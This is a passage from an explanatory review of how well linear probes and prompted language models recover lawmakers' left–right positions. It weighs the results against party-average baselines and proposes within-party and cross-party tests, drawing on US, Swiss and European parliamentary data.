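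$$R^2_{\text{party}} = \frac{pq\,\Delta^2}{pq\,\Delta^2 + p\,s_1^2 + q\,s_2^2}.$$

Pew Research Center gives averages of about −0.38 for House Democrats and 0.51 for House Republicans in the 117th Congress, the one after the Congress in the experiment, so $\Delta$ is about 0.89. Capital News Service's *Congress disagreeing on funding isn't new* (2025) reports a gap of just over 0.9 in the Senate and a comparable one in the House.

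The standard deviations take more guesswork. *How Congress Became a Partisan Battlefield* (2026), an example paper for a course on data analysis, uses Voteview's scores for the House. In the 2020s, it finds, 90% of Democrats score below −0.238 and 90% of Republicans above 0.307. If the scores in each party follow a bell curve, these cut-offs and the paper's latest party averages imply standard deviations of about 0.12 for Democrats and 0.17 for Republicans. With equal parties,

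$$R^2_{\text{party}} \approx \frac{0.25 \times 0.89^2}{0.25 \times 0.89^2 + 0.5\,(0.12^2 + 0.17^2)} \approx 0.90.$$

The paper also gives standard deviations for the whole period from 1947 to 2024, when the parties were often more mixed. Using those (0.167 and 0.177) lowers the result only to 0.87. Either way, a single number for each party would explain more of the variance than the best attention heads do.

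This estimate does not come from the 552 lawmakers themselves, but the exact figure would be easy to get. *Polarization in Congress* (Lewis, 2026) includes code that computes party averages and overlap for every Congress since 1879 from Voteview's public file. Computing the standard deviations would take only a few more lines.

A probe can order party colleagues better than chance and still explain less variance than party does, because the two measures penalize different mistakes. Suppose a probe places a party's members in roughly the right order but scatters them too widely. Its predictions will often be further from members' scores than the party average is, even though its ordering is better than chance.

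### Control tasks and altered scores

Kim and colleagues reasoned that a linear probe might be able to fit any systematic label because the attention heads contain so many numbers. To test this, they trained new probes on altered versions of the DW-NOMINATE scores.

This kind of check goes back to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an earlier language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it occurred. A probe can learn such labels only by memorizing them word by word. On the real task, a linear probe scored 97.2% and a small neural network 97.3%, but on the control task the linear probe scored 71.2% and the network 92.8%. Because the network could learn random labels nearly as well as real ones,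 its success on the real task was much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents it as the baseline for probes. Other papers have criticized this baseline. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights, so the control measures the model as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table can solve control tasks without learning any weights, by returning the label a word had in the training data or, for unfamiliar words, the most common label.

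The lookup table would be useless for lawmakers, because each name occurs only once and so never appears in both halves of the data. Since a probe can't benefit from memorizing random labels here, it should do badly on them whatever the model contains, and it did badly on the shuffled scores. That result doesn't test whether the probe uses only party, because shuffling scores across the whole Congress also breaks their link to party, so a probe that used only party would drop to chance too.

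The other two alterations were systematic. Cubing the scores changes the distances between lawmakers but keeps their order. Replacing each score $y$ with $\sin(10y)$ destroys the order, because the label rises and falls several times as $y$ moves from left to right. The table gives results for Llama-2's best heads and an estimate of what party averages alone would explain. The estimate assumes that the parties are equal in size and that each party's scores follow a bell curve with the average and standard deviation from the calculation above.

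| Scores the probe had to predict | Spearman correlation | Variance the probe explained | Variance party alone would explain (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.854 | 0.821 | 0.90 |
| Shuffled among all lawmakers | 0.152 | 0.019 | 0 |
| Cubed | 0.842 | 0.613 | 0.51 |
| Sine | 0.551 | 0.298 | 0.13 |

Cubing the scores barely affects the rank correlation, as expected, and the sine scores are much harder to predict. Kim and colleagues reasonably conclude that the probes cannot fit just any label. But a probe that detected only party would produce the same broad pattern. It would still separate the parties after cubing, and it would do worse on the sine scores because they vary so much within each party.

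The exact levels may be more informative than the pattern. On the cubed and sine scores, the probe explained more variance than party alone should, which fits the moderate within-party correlations calculated earlier. This is only a hint, because small changes in the assumed standard deviations shift the estimates in the last column by about 0.05, and cubing gives a few extreme members a lot of weight.

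A better control would shuffle the scores within each party, so that each Democrat received a Democrat's score and each Republican a Republican's. This would preserve the link between name and party but remove any link between names and differences within a party. Researchers would then refit all 1,024 probes, record the best result, and repeat the procedure many times. These results would form a party-only baseline that allowed for unequal parties, misplaced members and the luck of choosing the best head. If 0.854 were well above that baseline, the heads would have to contain information that distinguishes members of the same party. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Nourji reports this test.

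### A party baseline in the Swiss parliament

A study of Swiss politicians did include a party baseline, which outperformed the language models. In *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction*, Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026) asked several models to place the 225 people who sat in the National Council, the lower chamber, between 2015 and 2019 on a scale from 0 (right) to 10 (left). They computed the true positions from a random sample of 1,000 votes. They used the models' written answers instead of probing activations.

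Each prompt gave the member's name, party and party bloc, and included an instruction not to rely only on the party or bloc label. Some prompts also included three other members with their scores. The researchers' own system added information from a database of the parliament, such as a member's committees and canton. For comparison, the researchers gave every member the average score of their party or of their bloc. The last column of the table is calculated from the squared errors they report.

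| Predictor | Rank correlation | Average error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party average | 0.97 | 0.30 | 97% |
| Bloc average | 0.97 | 0.33 | 97% |
| GPT-5, no examples | 0.94 | 0.75 | 86% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 0.94 | 0.61 | 92% |
| GPT-5 with database summary, three examples | 0.94 | 0.58 | 92% |
| Qwen3-32B, no examples | 0.86 | 1.11 | 73% |

GPT-5's average error for Swiss politicians is two and a half times that of a predictor that gives every member of a party the same score. GPT-5's rank correlation of 0.94 would, on its own, suggest very good knowledge of these politicians.

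The party average does even better in Switzerland than in the US because there are more parties. For any number of parties that do not overlap, with shares $p_i$, a bare label that places them in the right order has a correlation of

$$\rho_{\text{label}} = \sqrt{1 - \sum_i p_i^3}.$$

Six parties of equal size would give 0.99. The Swiss blocs are unequal, but 0.97 is still close to this limit, so information about individuals could raise the score only slightly.

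The baseline also has an advantage over GPT-5 because it uses the true scores. These give it each party's exact position on this scale, and the right answer for anyone who is their party's only member. Small parties can't explain much of the advantage, since the coarser bloc averages do almost as well. The exact party positions probably matter more. When GPT-5 was given three scored examples, its average error fell from 0.75 to 0.61 but its rank correlation stayed at 0.94, which suggests that the examples mostly helped it use the scale.

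GPT-5 also misjudged whole parties. It tended to place Social Democrats further to the right than their votes did, including one it scored at 6.5 whose votes gave 9.0. Yuan and colleagues could separate the two kinds of error by asking GPT-5 for a single score per party as a baseline. If its scores for individual members were no more accurate than this baseline, they would add nothing useful beyond what party membership already gives.

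## Differences between members of the same party

A probe that detected only party membership would give Elizabeth Warren and Joe Manchin nearly the same score, because both were Democratic senators in the 116th Congress. But Warren's voting record is among the most liberal in the Senate, while Manchin sometimes voted with the Republicans. The published correlations suggest that probes can distinguish such colleagues to some extent. If the probes separate the parties perfectly, the published figures imply a within-party correlation of about 0.42 to 0.54. Researchers would have to analyze each party separately to measure the within-party correlation directly.

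### What the probe studies report

Kim and colleagues calculated all their lawmaker correlations for Democrats and Republicans together, and so did Nourji. In one plot of predicted against actual scores, Kim and colleagues label nine well-known members, including Manchin, the moderate Republican Susan Collins and the left-wing Democrat Ilhan Omar, but they do not report how well the probe ranked members within either party. Their data and code are public, so anyone could rerun the probes and split the predictions by party.

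Nourji also plots the share of legislators whose predicted score has the correct sign. Since Democrats in recent Congresses score below zero and Republicans above it, this share also measures how well a probe separates the parties.

A 2026 thesis by Zhang extends the lawmaker probe to pictures. Zhang applied a probe trained on politicians' names to the activations of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images as well as text, while it processed 550 official portraits of members of the 116th Congress. The average probe score for a portrait correlated with the member's DW-NOMINATE score at 0.54. The correlation was 0.58 for 1,367 images members had posted on Twitter, with scores averaged by member. Zhang takes this as evidence that the model represents identity, party and ideology at least partly along one shared direction.

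Party alone could produce correlations of this size. If party explains about 90% of the variance in DW-NOMINATE, as estimated earlier, the two correlate at about 0.95. If the portrait scores contained information only about party, their correlation with DW-NOMINATE would be 0.95 times their correlation with party. A correlation of 0.57 with party would then be enough to produce a correlation of 0.54 with DW-NOMINATE.

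In the European Parliament, country matters as well as party. For the 695 members who sat from 1999 to 2004, Nourji's best heads reached 0.415 on Llama-2, 0.667 on Llama-3.1 and 0.458 on Qwen-2.5. These members came from 15 countries and several political groups, so a head that stored only each member's country and group might do as well. Nourji says a stronger claim about ideology would require controlling for party or country.

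### Three tests for a probe

The simplest test is to take the predictions for held-out members and compute a separate Spearman correlation for each party. With $n$ members and a correlation of $r$, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh} r \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

Kim and colleagues used a Congress of about 552 members, so each party would have about 276 if the split were even. With that many members, a correlation of 0.42 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, which excludes zero. With only the 50 or so senators of one party, the interval would be about 0.16 to 0.63. Researchers would also need to choose the attention head using only the training half of the data, because picking the best of 1,024 heads on the test data would inflate the correlation by chance.

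Even a good probe should have a lower correlation within a party than overall, because members of the same party differ less from each other. Suppose a probe's predictions equal the true scores plus random errors with a standard deviation of 0.15. With the party averages and standard deviations estimated earlier, the ordinary correlation between its predictions and the scores would be 0.95 overall, but only 0.62 among Democrats and 0.75 among Republicans, even though the errors are equally large in all three cases. A within-party correlation of 0.5 would therefore not mean that the probe had failed.

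It might still understate what the model has stored, since a probe fitted to both parties has little reason to use finer information. To correct for this, researchers could subtract the party average from each score before training a new probe:

$$\tilde y^{(i)} = y^{(i)} - \bar y_{p(i)},$$

where $p(i)$ is the party of politician $i$ and the averages come from the training half. Party membership no longer helps to predict these adjusted scores, so a probe that succeeds on them must use something else. Barenholtz did something similar for places, by removing country information from the activations, and the correlations within countries rose. If the same happened with politicians, the head would contain differences between colleagues that the original probe had mostly ignored.

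The third test is to train a probe on one party and use it to order the members of the other. Each party has about as many members as one of Kim and colleagues' random halves, so the probe would have about as much training data as in the original experiment. If a model places everyone on a common left–right scale, a probe that learns to separate Warren from Manchin should also separate Collins from a conservative Republican such as Mike Lee.

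A probe that adds up stored facts could fail this test badly. Suppose one of the facts is a reputation for working with the other party. Democrats with that reputation tend to be relatively conservative, so a probe trained on Democrats would learn to score them as more conservative. The same weight would put Collins to the right of Lee among Republicans, and the correlation would be negative. Other facts, such as membership of a caucus that exists in only one party, wouldn't help the probe rank members of the other party and would pull the correlation towards zero.

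A clearly positive result would count against these versions of the stored-facts reading, but not all versions. The probe could still be detecting a fact such as "supports abortion rights", which indicates a more left-wing position in either party. The model could also have memorized DW-NOMINATE scores, which would pass all three tests. Politicians whose published score differs from their reputation would be useful for checking this.

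### How ChatGPT orders party colleagues

Some researchers have asked language models directly how liberal or conservative politicians are, and reported results within each party. Because these studies examine the models' answers rather than their activations, they can show that a model has stored differences between members of the same party, but not that the lawmaker probes detect those differences.

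In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT-3.5 compare the 102 senators of the 116th Congress in pairs. A typical question began "Based on past voting records and statements, which senator is more liberal" and gave two names with party and state, as in "D-MA". When both senators were Republicans, the question asked who was more conservative, because ChatGPT often replied that neither was liberal. ChatGPT compared each of the 5,151 possible pairs three times.

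To turn the answers into a scale, Wu and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a method for rating competitors from the results of their matches. Each senator $i$ gets a position $\lambda_i$, and the chance that ChatGPT calls senator $i$ more conservative than senator $j$ depends on how far apart they are:

$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ over } j)}{P(j \text{ over } i)} = \lambda_i - \lambda_j.$$

A tie counts as half a win for each. Scales built from separate rounds of comparisons correlated at 0.997 or more, so the answers were very stable.

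The resulting positions correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.967 across all senators, 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. The first figure is unimpressive because the questions stated each senator's party, which alone would correlate with the scores at about 0.95. The correlations within each party are more informative because all the senators being ranked have the same party label. Treating each party as a sample of 50 senators gives intervals of about 0.73 to 0.90 for the Democrats and 0.45 to 0.79 for the Republicans. ChatGPT clearly ranked the senators within both parties better than chance, and probably did better on the Democrats.

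In *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, O'Hagan and Schein report similar results from a simpler method. They gave gpt-3.5-turbo a list of the senators of the 114th Congress (2015 to 2017) and asked it to score each one, with negative numbers for the left and positive numbers for the right. They repeated this with the names in different random orders, put the scores on the same scale, and averaged them. The averages correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.97 overall, and at 0.83 and 0.72 within the two parties. They say the scores are based only on the senators' names, which makes the test closer to the lawmaker probes than one that also gives party and state.

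The two studies are not fully independent, since both used versions of GPT-3.5 and many senators served in both Congresses. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and a newer model may well have stored more about each senator. It might still not place them accurately, since GPT-5 failed to beat a simple party average in Switzerland.

O'Hagan and Schein also had the model score a sample of 250 tweets from each senator, and compared the average with the score based on the senator's name. With their best prompt, the two scores had a correlation of 0.94 across all senators but 0.47 among Republicans. Two simpler prompts gave correlations of 0.29 and 0.0 among Republicans. The high overall correlation again comes largely from the difference between the parties.

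All of these within-party correlations, apart from those for tweets, are higher than the 0.42 to 0.54 implied for the probes. This doesn't establish that the probes missed available information, because the studies differ in other ways. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, compared with about 7 billion in the models that Kim and colleagues probed. Senators are also better known than most House members, and averaging over thousands of comparisons or repeated lists removes a lot of noise. A fair comparison would put Wu and colleagues' questions to Llama-2-7b-chat and compare its answers with a probe on the same model, for the same senators. If the answers ranked senators within each party much better than the probe did, the model must hold relevant information that the probed head lacked or the probe failed to extract.

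### When the voting score and the reputation disagree

Bernie Sanders is widely seen as the most left-wing senator, but DW-NOMINATE places him closer to the centre than Warren or Kamala Harris. It also places the "Squad", a group of four left-wing House members that includes Omar and Ocasio-Cortez, closer to the centre than their reputation suggests.

Protest votes have this effect because the procedure places all legislators on a single line. It gives each bill a dividing point on that line and predicts that legislators on one side will vote yes and those on the other will vote no. When the far left opposes a bill for not going far enough and the right opposes it for going too far, the two ends vote together against the middle, which no single dividing point can produce.

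Consider 100 votes in a small legislature:

- On 90 bills, all Democrats vote yes and all Republicans vote no.
- On six bills, one left-wing Democrat joins the Republicans in protest.
- On four bills, one moderate Democrat joins the Republicans, while the left-winger votes yes.

If the procedure puts the left-winger at the far left, it gets that member's six protest votes wrong. If it puts the left-winger between the moderate and the Republicans, it gets the protest votes right and makes only four errors, one on each bill the moderate opposed. Counting errors therefore favours ranking the left-winger as the most conservative Democrat. DW-NOMINATE uses probabilities instead of error counts, so the effect is more gradual, but protest votes still move a member's estimated position towards the centre.

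Such cases show whether a model has copied the published score. In Wu and colleagues' study, ChatGPT ranked Sanders as the most liberal senator, followed by Warren. In O'Hagan and Schein's study, the model put Sanders well to the left of everyone else. Neither result matches what a model would produce by repeating DW-NOMINATE scores. Wu and colleagues still believe the scores were in ChatGPT's training data, because it could correctly explain what DW-NOMINATE is.

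The answers look more like perceived ideology, meaning where informed observers place a politician. The political scientists Daniel Hopkins and Hans Noel measured this by asking political activists to compare senators in pairs. Wu and colleagues used results from Hopkins and Noel's April 2021 survey, in which 1,110 activists compared the senators of the 117th Congress. The activists also named Sanders and Warren as the most liberal.

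Perceived ideology and voting scores are themselves closely related, so Wu and colleagues computed partial correlations. These measure how strongly two quantities agree once the part that a third can predict has been removed from both. For quantities $a$ and $b$ with $c$ held fixed, the formula is

$$r_{ab\cdot c} = \frac{r_{ab} - r_{ac}\,r_{bc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ac}^2)(1-r_{bc}^2)}}.$$

They compared ChatGPT's scale with DW-NOMINATE, perceived ideology and CFscores. CFscores estimate a politician's position from who donates to their campaigns. Each figure in the table is for one measure, with the other two held fixed.

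| Senators | DW-NOMINATE | Perceived ideology | CFscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.441 | 0.621 | 0.300 |
| Democrats | 0.578 | 0.592 | 0.334 |
| Republicans | 0.467 | 0.678 | −0.360 |

ChatGPT's answers are closest to the activists' ratings, though for Democrats the difference is negligible. The answers also correlate with voting records in a way that reputation does not explain. This correlation could come from news about particular votes or from the published DW-NOMINATE scores, so the results rule out that ChatGPT simply copies those scores, but not that it makes some use of them. Wu and colleagues also tried to predict the activists' ratings. Adding ChatGPT's scale to DW-NOMINATE significantly improved the prediction in both parties, but adding DW-NOMINATE to ChatGPT's scale did not.

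O'Hagan and Schein call language models "Zeitgeist machines", which reproduce what the public believes about a politician, whether or not it is true. The Republican rankings show that reputation is not always a more accurate measure of ideology than votes. ChatGPT ranked Mitch McConnell as the second most conservative senator, while DW-NOMINATE ranks him 38th. It placed Chuck Grassley 8th and Lindsey Graham 11th, while DW-NOMINATE has them 48th and 45th. Wu and colleagues suggest that these gaps reflect public stances on Donald Trump, his policies and his nominees. ChatGPT may also have ranked McConnell as more conservative because he led the Senate Republicans.

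Researchers could make the same comparison for a probe by computing, within each party, the partial correlation between its predictions and senators' perceived ideology, with DW-NOMINATE held fixed. If the probe read a stored copy of the score, its predictions would show little or no agreement with perceived ideology beyond what the votes predict. A positive correlation would be strong evidence against that explanation, because training on DW-NOMINATE scores pushes the probe's predictions toward the voting record wherever it conflicts with perceived ideology.

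Sanders alone would make a poor test. He sits as an independent, so a probe that relied on party labels might place him between the parties because he has neither label. The Squad would be a better test, since its members have the same party label as other Democrats. But four members out of 552 have almost no effect on an overall correlation, so researchers would have to leave all four out of the training data and report the probe's prediction for each one. Hopkins and Noel's surveys compared senators, so a larger test in the House would need a new measure of reputation.

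### Gun control and the 2022 vote

ChatGPT's knowledge of senators is not limited to their general position. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a question about who was more likely to support gun control. The resulting scale correlated with the liberal–conservative scale at −0.943 overall, but only at −0.570 among Democrats and −0.684 among Republicans. (The sign is negative because a high score on one scale means conservative and on the other means support for gun control.)

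Many of the differences make sense. Sanders, the most liberal senator on the general scale, was in the middle of the Democrats on guns, an issue on which he has been cautious because of Vermont's hunting traditions. Mark Kelly, a centrist Democrat on the general scale, was among the strongest supporters of gun control. He campaigned for it after a gunman shot his wife, the former representative Gabby Giffords. Pat Toomey, who had broken with his party to support background checks, ranked as the Republican most in favour of gun control.

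A model could have stored these positions as separate facts, some of them possibly from interest groups' ratings. To test the scale on something new, Wu and colleagues used the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, a gun law that the Senate passed in 2022, after ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021. Every Democratic senator voted for the bill, so they looked only at the 45 Republicans on their list who voted on it. Among senators with the same DW-NOMINATE score, those placed 0.1 higher on the gun-control scale, which runs from 0 to 1, had about 8.6 times the odds of voting yes. The estimate is rough (95% interval about 1.7 to 43) but unlikely to be due to chance. DW-NOMINATE was not a significant predictor once the gun-control scale was included.

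The model cannot have recalled a vote that had not happened yet, but it could have recalled senators' earlier statements and votes on guns, which are a good guide to how they will vote later. So the result shows that stored information about individuals can support new predictions, and that ChatGPT does not answer every political question from one left–right ranking. This fits the view that a model stores many facts about each politician. The model might also combine those facts into a general scale when a question requires one.

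### Knowing the order without knowing the amounts

A model could learn that Warren is more liberal than Manchin without storing a score for either, because news articles often compare politicians but rarely print their scores. In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) tested this idea by asking seven language models about four Japanese and four South Korean parties. The correct answers came from the Manifesto Project, whose coders record how much of each party's election manifesto deals with each issue, so the study is about how much parties emphasize an issue, not where they stand on it.

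Some questions named all four parties in a country and asked which put the most emphasis on an issue. The models were right 58.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% for always naming the party that was most often the right answer. Other questions asked how much emphasis a single party put on an issue, with four possible levels from "not really addressed" to "a core priority". The models were right 22.4% of the time on these, compared with 37.9% for always choosing the lowest level.

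| Task | Models | Best fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Give one party's exact level | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Give one party's level to within one step | 58.8% | 80.7% |

The models mostly set the levels too high. They called an issue a moderate or core priority in 72.2% of cases, while the manifestos justified this in 33.7%. But much of the parties' order survived these errors. When Attia and Chudziak ranked the parties by the levels a model had given them separately, the top party was correct in 52.8% of the 36 cases where one party had the highest level. Asking the models directly gave 60.0% on the same cases, but this small difference could easily be chance.

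Attia and Chudziak think the models never learned the amounts, because manifesto percentages rarely appear in ordinary text. Another explanation is that the models did not know what the answer options meant. An issue was scored as a core priority if it took up more than 10% of the manifesto, but the question described the levels only in words. Accuracy rose to 95.6% when the prompt stated the correct levels. This shows that the models could use the four options, but it doesn't show that they knew the boundaries between them. Attia and Chudziak acknowledge that this test can't rule out that the models failed to convert what they knew into the right level.

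Under either explanation, a probe could achieve a good rank correlation within a party even if the model had not stored DW-NOMINATE scores or any other numbers. The model might contain only a rough order, while the probe learned the size of the differences from its training labels. This possibility also helps explain how a probe can put party colleagues in roughly the right order and still explain less variance than party averages do.

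Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied their lawmaker probes to 411 political parties around the world. They used prompts that named a party and its country, and compared the predictions with left–right scores from the Manifesto Project. The overall correlation was 0.531, but it reached 0.920 in New Zealand, 0.916 in Australia and 0.883 in Canada. In some other countries it was weak or negative. The probes could evidently order parties within some countries better than across all of them. This is limited evidence for a common scale, because each country has only a few parties and names such as "Labour", "Conservative" and "Green" indicate much about a party's position.

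### Could state, district and caucus explain the order?

Even a clear within-party correlation might come from simple facts. A Democrat from West Virginia is probably more conservative than one from Massachusetts, and a House member from a closely contested district is probably more moderate than one from a safe seat. Members also join ideological groups, such as the Congressional Progressive Caucus or the conservative House Freedom Caucus. If a model had stored each politician's party, state and caucus, a probe could use those facts to order party colleagues fairly well, even if the model had no left–right scale.

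The objection applies especially to Wu and colleagues' results, because their questions included each senator's state, so ChatGPT did not need to retrieve it. O'Hagan and Schein got similar correlations from names alone, but their model could have retrieved the states.

ChatGPT's explanations sometimes include facts more specific to the individual politician. When it judged Ed Markey of Massachusetts more liberal than Cory Booker of New Jersey, it mentioned that Markey had co-authored the Green New Deal resolution. Wu and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reveal what produced the choice, since the model may generate them to fit an answer it has already given.

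To test the objection, researchers could build a predictor from public facts about each member and see how well it orders party colleagues. A simple version is

$$\hat y^{(i)} = a_{p(i)} + b_{p(i)}\,v_i + \sum_k c_k f_{ik},$$

where $v_i$ is the Republican share of the last presidential vote in the member's state or district, and $f_{ik}$ is 1 if the member belongs to caucus $k$ and 0 otherwise. The values of $a$ and $b$ differ between the parties. Researchers would fit this predictor on the same training half as the probe and test it on the same held-out members. It makes sense to run it first without the caucuses, because joining one is partly a statement of ideology, whereas the state or district is only a hint.

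Comparing the two within-party correlations would not be enough, since a probe and a predictor can both correlate with the true scores at 0.5 for different reasons. If their predictions correlated with each other at 0.8 among members of one party, the partial correlation between the probe and the true scores, controlling for the predictor, would be only 0.19, and nearly everything the probe had found would also be available from the public facts. If they correlated at 0.3, the partial correlation would be 0.42, and the probe would have to be picking up a good deal more information about individual members.

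The test would show how much of the within-party order requires more than a few facts from a reference book, but not whether the model has a common scale. If the probe added information beyond those facts, that information could just be other facts, such as a member's reputation or position on guns. If the probe added nothing, a scale could still exist, because the model might use state and caucus to place politicians on it.

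An even simpler check for the Senate would be to count how often a probe correctly orders two senators who share both party and state, as most states' senators did in the 116th Congress. ChatGPT's answers did not depend on party and state alone, since it ranked one of Kentucky's Republican senators, McConnell, as more conservative than the other, Rand Paul. By DW-NOMINATE, Paul is one of the two most conservative senators and McConnell is 38th.

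## Little-known, invented and recent politicians

Elizabeth Warren probably appears in many thousands of a language model's training documents, and any of them could help a probe place her on a left–right scale. Researchers can reduce the influence of these documents by testing little-known politicians, invented names, or people who entered politics after the model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends.

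A probe should be less accurate when the model stores less information about a politician, whether the probe reads separate facts or a common left–right scale. The two explanations predict different results only when the prompt describes an unknown person's views.

### Members of the European Parliament

Nourji fitted new probes for the 695 people who sat in the European Parliament between 1999 and 2004, most of whom probably get far less coverage in English than members of Congress. Their scores come from the political scientists Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland, who applied the method behind NOMINATE to votes in that parliament, so the labels are close counterparts of the American ones. The prompt was the same except that it mentioned the European Parliament instead of the United States and 1999 instead of 2019.

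The table gives the Spearman correlation for each model's best attention head. The last column is approximate because it is the held-out score plus the gap that Nourji reports between the training and held-out halves.

| Model | US Congresses of 1999–2005 | European Parliament, held-out half | European Parliament, training half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.828 to 0.839 | 0.415 | 0.55 |
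| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.866 to 0.874 | 0.667 | 0.74 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.798 to 0.813 | 0.458 | 0.63 |

A probe could reach the European scores without much knowledge. In this parliament, 57.1% of members have a score above zero, which places them on the right. By the formula for two separate parties, a probe that put every member on the correct side of zero and ordered each side at random would score 3 × 0.571 × 0.429, or about 0.73. If it put only a share $a$ of each side's members on the correct side, it would score about $0.73\,(2a-1)$. Such a probe would match Llama-2's result by putting 78% of members on the correct side, Qwen's with 81% and Llama-3.1's with 95%.

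The gap between the two halves was also much wider than for the 116th Congress: 0.133, 0.075 and 0.169 for the three models, in the order of the table, against 0.023, 0.010 and 0.019. Ordinary overfitting, which matters more when the real signal is weak, explains some of the shortfall. But most of it was already present on the members used to fit the probe, where Llama-2's best probe reached only about 0.55, compared with 0.88 for the 116th Congress. The heads therefore seem to contain less usable information about these politicians.

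One possible reason is that the European data are old. Nourji tested this with the three US Congresses that sat in roughly the same years. The probes did nearly as well on those as on the 116th, so age cannot be the main cause. Age may still contribute more than the comparison suggests, because many members of those Congresses, such as Nancy Pelosi and Mitch McConnell, stayed in the news for another two decades, whereas a European member who left in 2004 may have had little coverage since.

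Nourji considers three other explanations: these politicians appear less often in English text, much of the text about them is in other languages, and the European left–right dimension doesn't match the American one well. The evidence on language is mixed. Llama-3.1 did far better than Llama-2, which could reflect its broader multilingual training, but Qwen-2.5, with similarly broad coverage, did hardly better than Llama-2.

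A difference between the American and European left–right dimensions is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Nourji trained new probes on European scores, so the probes could use whichever direction best predicted those scores, whether or not it matched the American one. The difference would hurt the probes' performance only if the models had a good scale for American politics and nothing comparable for European politics.

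Splitting the European results by country would help separate these explanations. Britain had 87 of the members, and they must be among the best covered in English. If scarce English text is the problem, a probe should order them much better than it orders, say, the Portuguese members. Nourji recommends country-level analysis as a next step.

American state legislators would make an even cleaner test. Most are obscure, but they belong to the same two parties as members of Congress, argue about similar issues and are covered in English. If a probe did as badly on them as on the European members, neither language nor a foreign political system could explain it. Political scientists have estimated left–right scores for thousands of state legislators, but no published probe study seems to have tested them.

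### American probes on foreign parties

Kim and colleagues' test on 411 foreign parties was harder because it applied the Llama-2 probes trained on the US Congress without retraining them. Each prompt asked for a statement by an unnamed lawmaker, so the model could use only what it had stored about the party and its country.

The overall correlation with the parties' left–right scores was 0.531. It was between 0.845 and 0.920 in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but weak or negative in some other countries.

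A high correlation in a single country can easily arise by chance. If a country has five parties, a random order will correlate with the true one at 0.9 or more about once in 24 tries, so a few such results are likely among dozens of countries. But chance would not make them more likely in English-speaking countries, and these four all have English as a main language. Their parties are well covered in English text, and their politics resembles America's more than most countries' does, so the pattern is consistent with both scarce information and a mismatch between left–right dimensions in other countries.

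The negative correlations may be more informative, because if the model had no information about a country's parties, the correlation should be near zero. A clearly negative one suggests that the probe picked up something that tends to order the parties backwards, although with so few parties it could also be chance. One plausible cause is the word "liberal", which means left-wing in American politics but in much of Europe describes parties that favour free markets and often sit right of centre.

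In Australia, the probe can't be relying on the word "Liberal" alone, because the Liberal Party is the main conservative party there, and a probe that put it on the left could hardly have reached 0.916. The model must have retrieved something about the party beyond its name. This is evidence that what the probe learned from American lawmakers applies elsewhere, and that the probe doesn't respond only to the labels "Democrat" and "Republican". The result doesn't show whether the model places the parties on a common scale or has merely stored that Australia's Liberals resemble Republicans.

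### Sorting politicians by how well a model knows them

Moving from Congress to Europe changes the language, the party system and the coverage at once. Comparing well-known and obscure members of a single legislature would be simpler. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Nourji breaks down the results this way, though there are several methods for doing so.

The crudest way to estimate how many facts a model has stored about a politician is to count news mentions. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) did this to choose the sample for *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, a study of how language models judge politicians. But these counts don't directly measure what a model has stored.

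Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, measure recognition of a name by asking 36 models what they know about it, adding a short description such as the person's job. Another model checks each answer against a reference text and counts it only if it contains a correct, specific fact that the description did not give away. A name's score is the share of models that pass. Invented people score 0.02 or less, so lucky guesses add almost nothing to the scores. Differences between names account for 56% of the variance in the results, and differences between models account for 9%.

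They designed this mainly for researchers, prizewinners and software, but two of their findings could matter for politicians. First, being one of many names attached to something famous earns little recognition. People credited on GPT-5's system card, OpenAI's document on the model's safety, score only 0.09, and an ordinary House member, one of 435, might be in a similar position. Second, in a set of 258 news events, recognition depended on how much attention an event got at its peak, not on how long the attention lasted. If the same applies to people, years in office would be a poor guide to which members a model knows, and a new member at the centre of one scandal could be better known than a veteran committee chair.

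Interpreting a probe on Llama-2 requires knowing what Llama-2 itself has stored about a politician. Asking the model whether it knows the politician would not establish this, because Li and Shi found that models' reports of their own knowledge mostly reflect how well documented something seems likely to be. It would be better to ask for checkable facts, such as a member's committees or previous job, and to leave out party, since that is the fact whose role is in dispute.

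A model's activations also contain signals of whether it recognizes a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for these signals with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In Google's Gemma 2 models they found one feature that was active almost only on known names and another that was active almost only on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated the first and the misspelled "Michael Joordan" the second. The same features worked for basketball players, films, cities and songs, but the study did not test politicians. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Nourji probed, had similar features.

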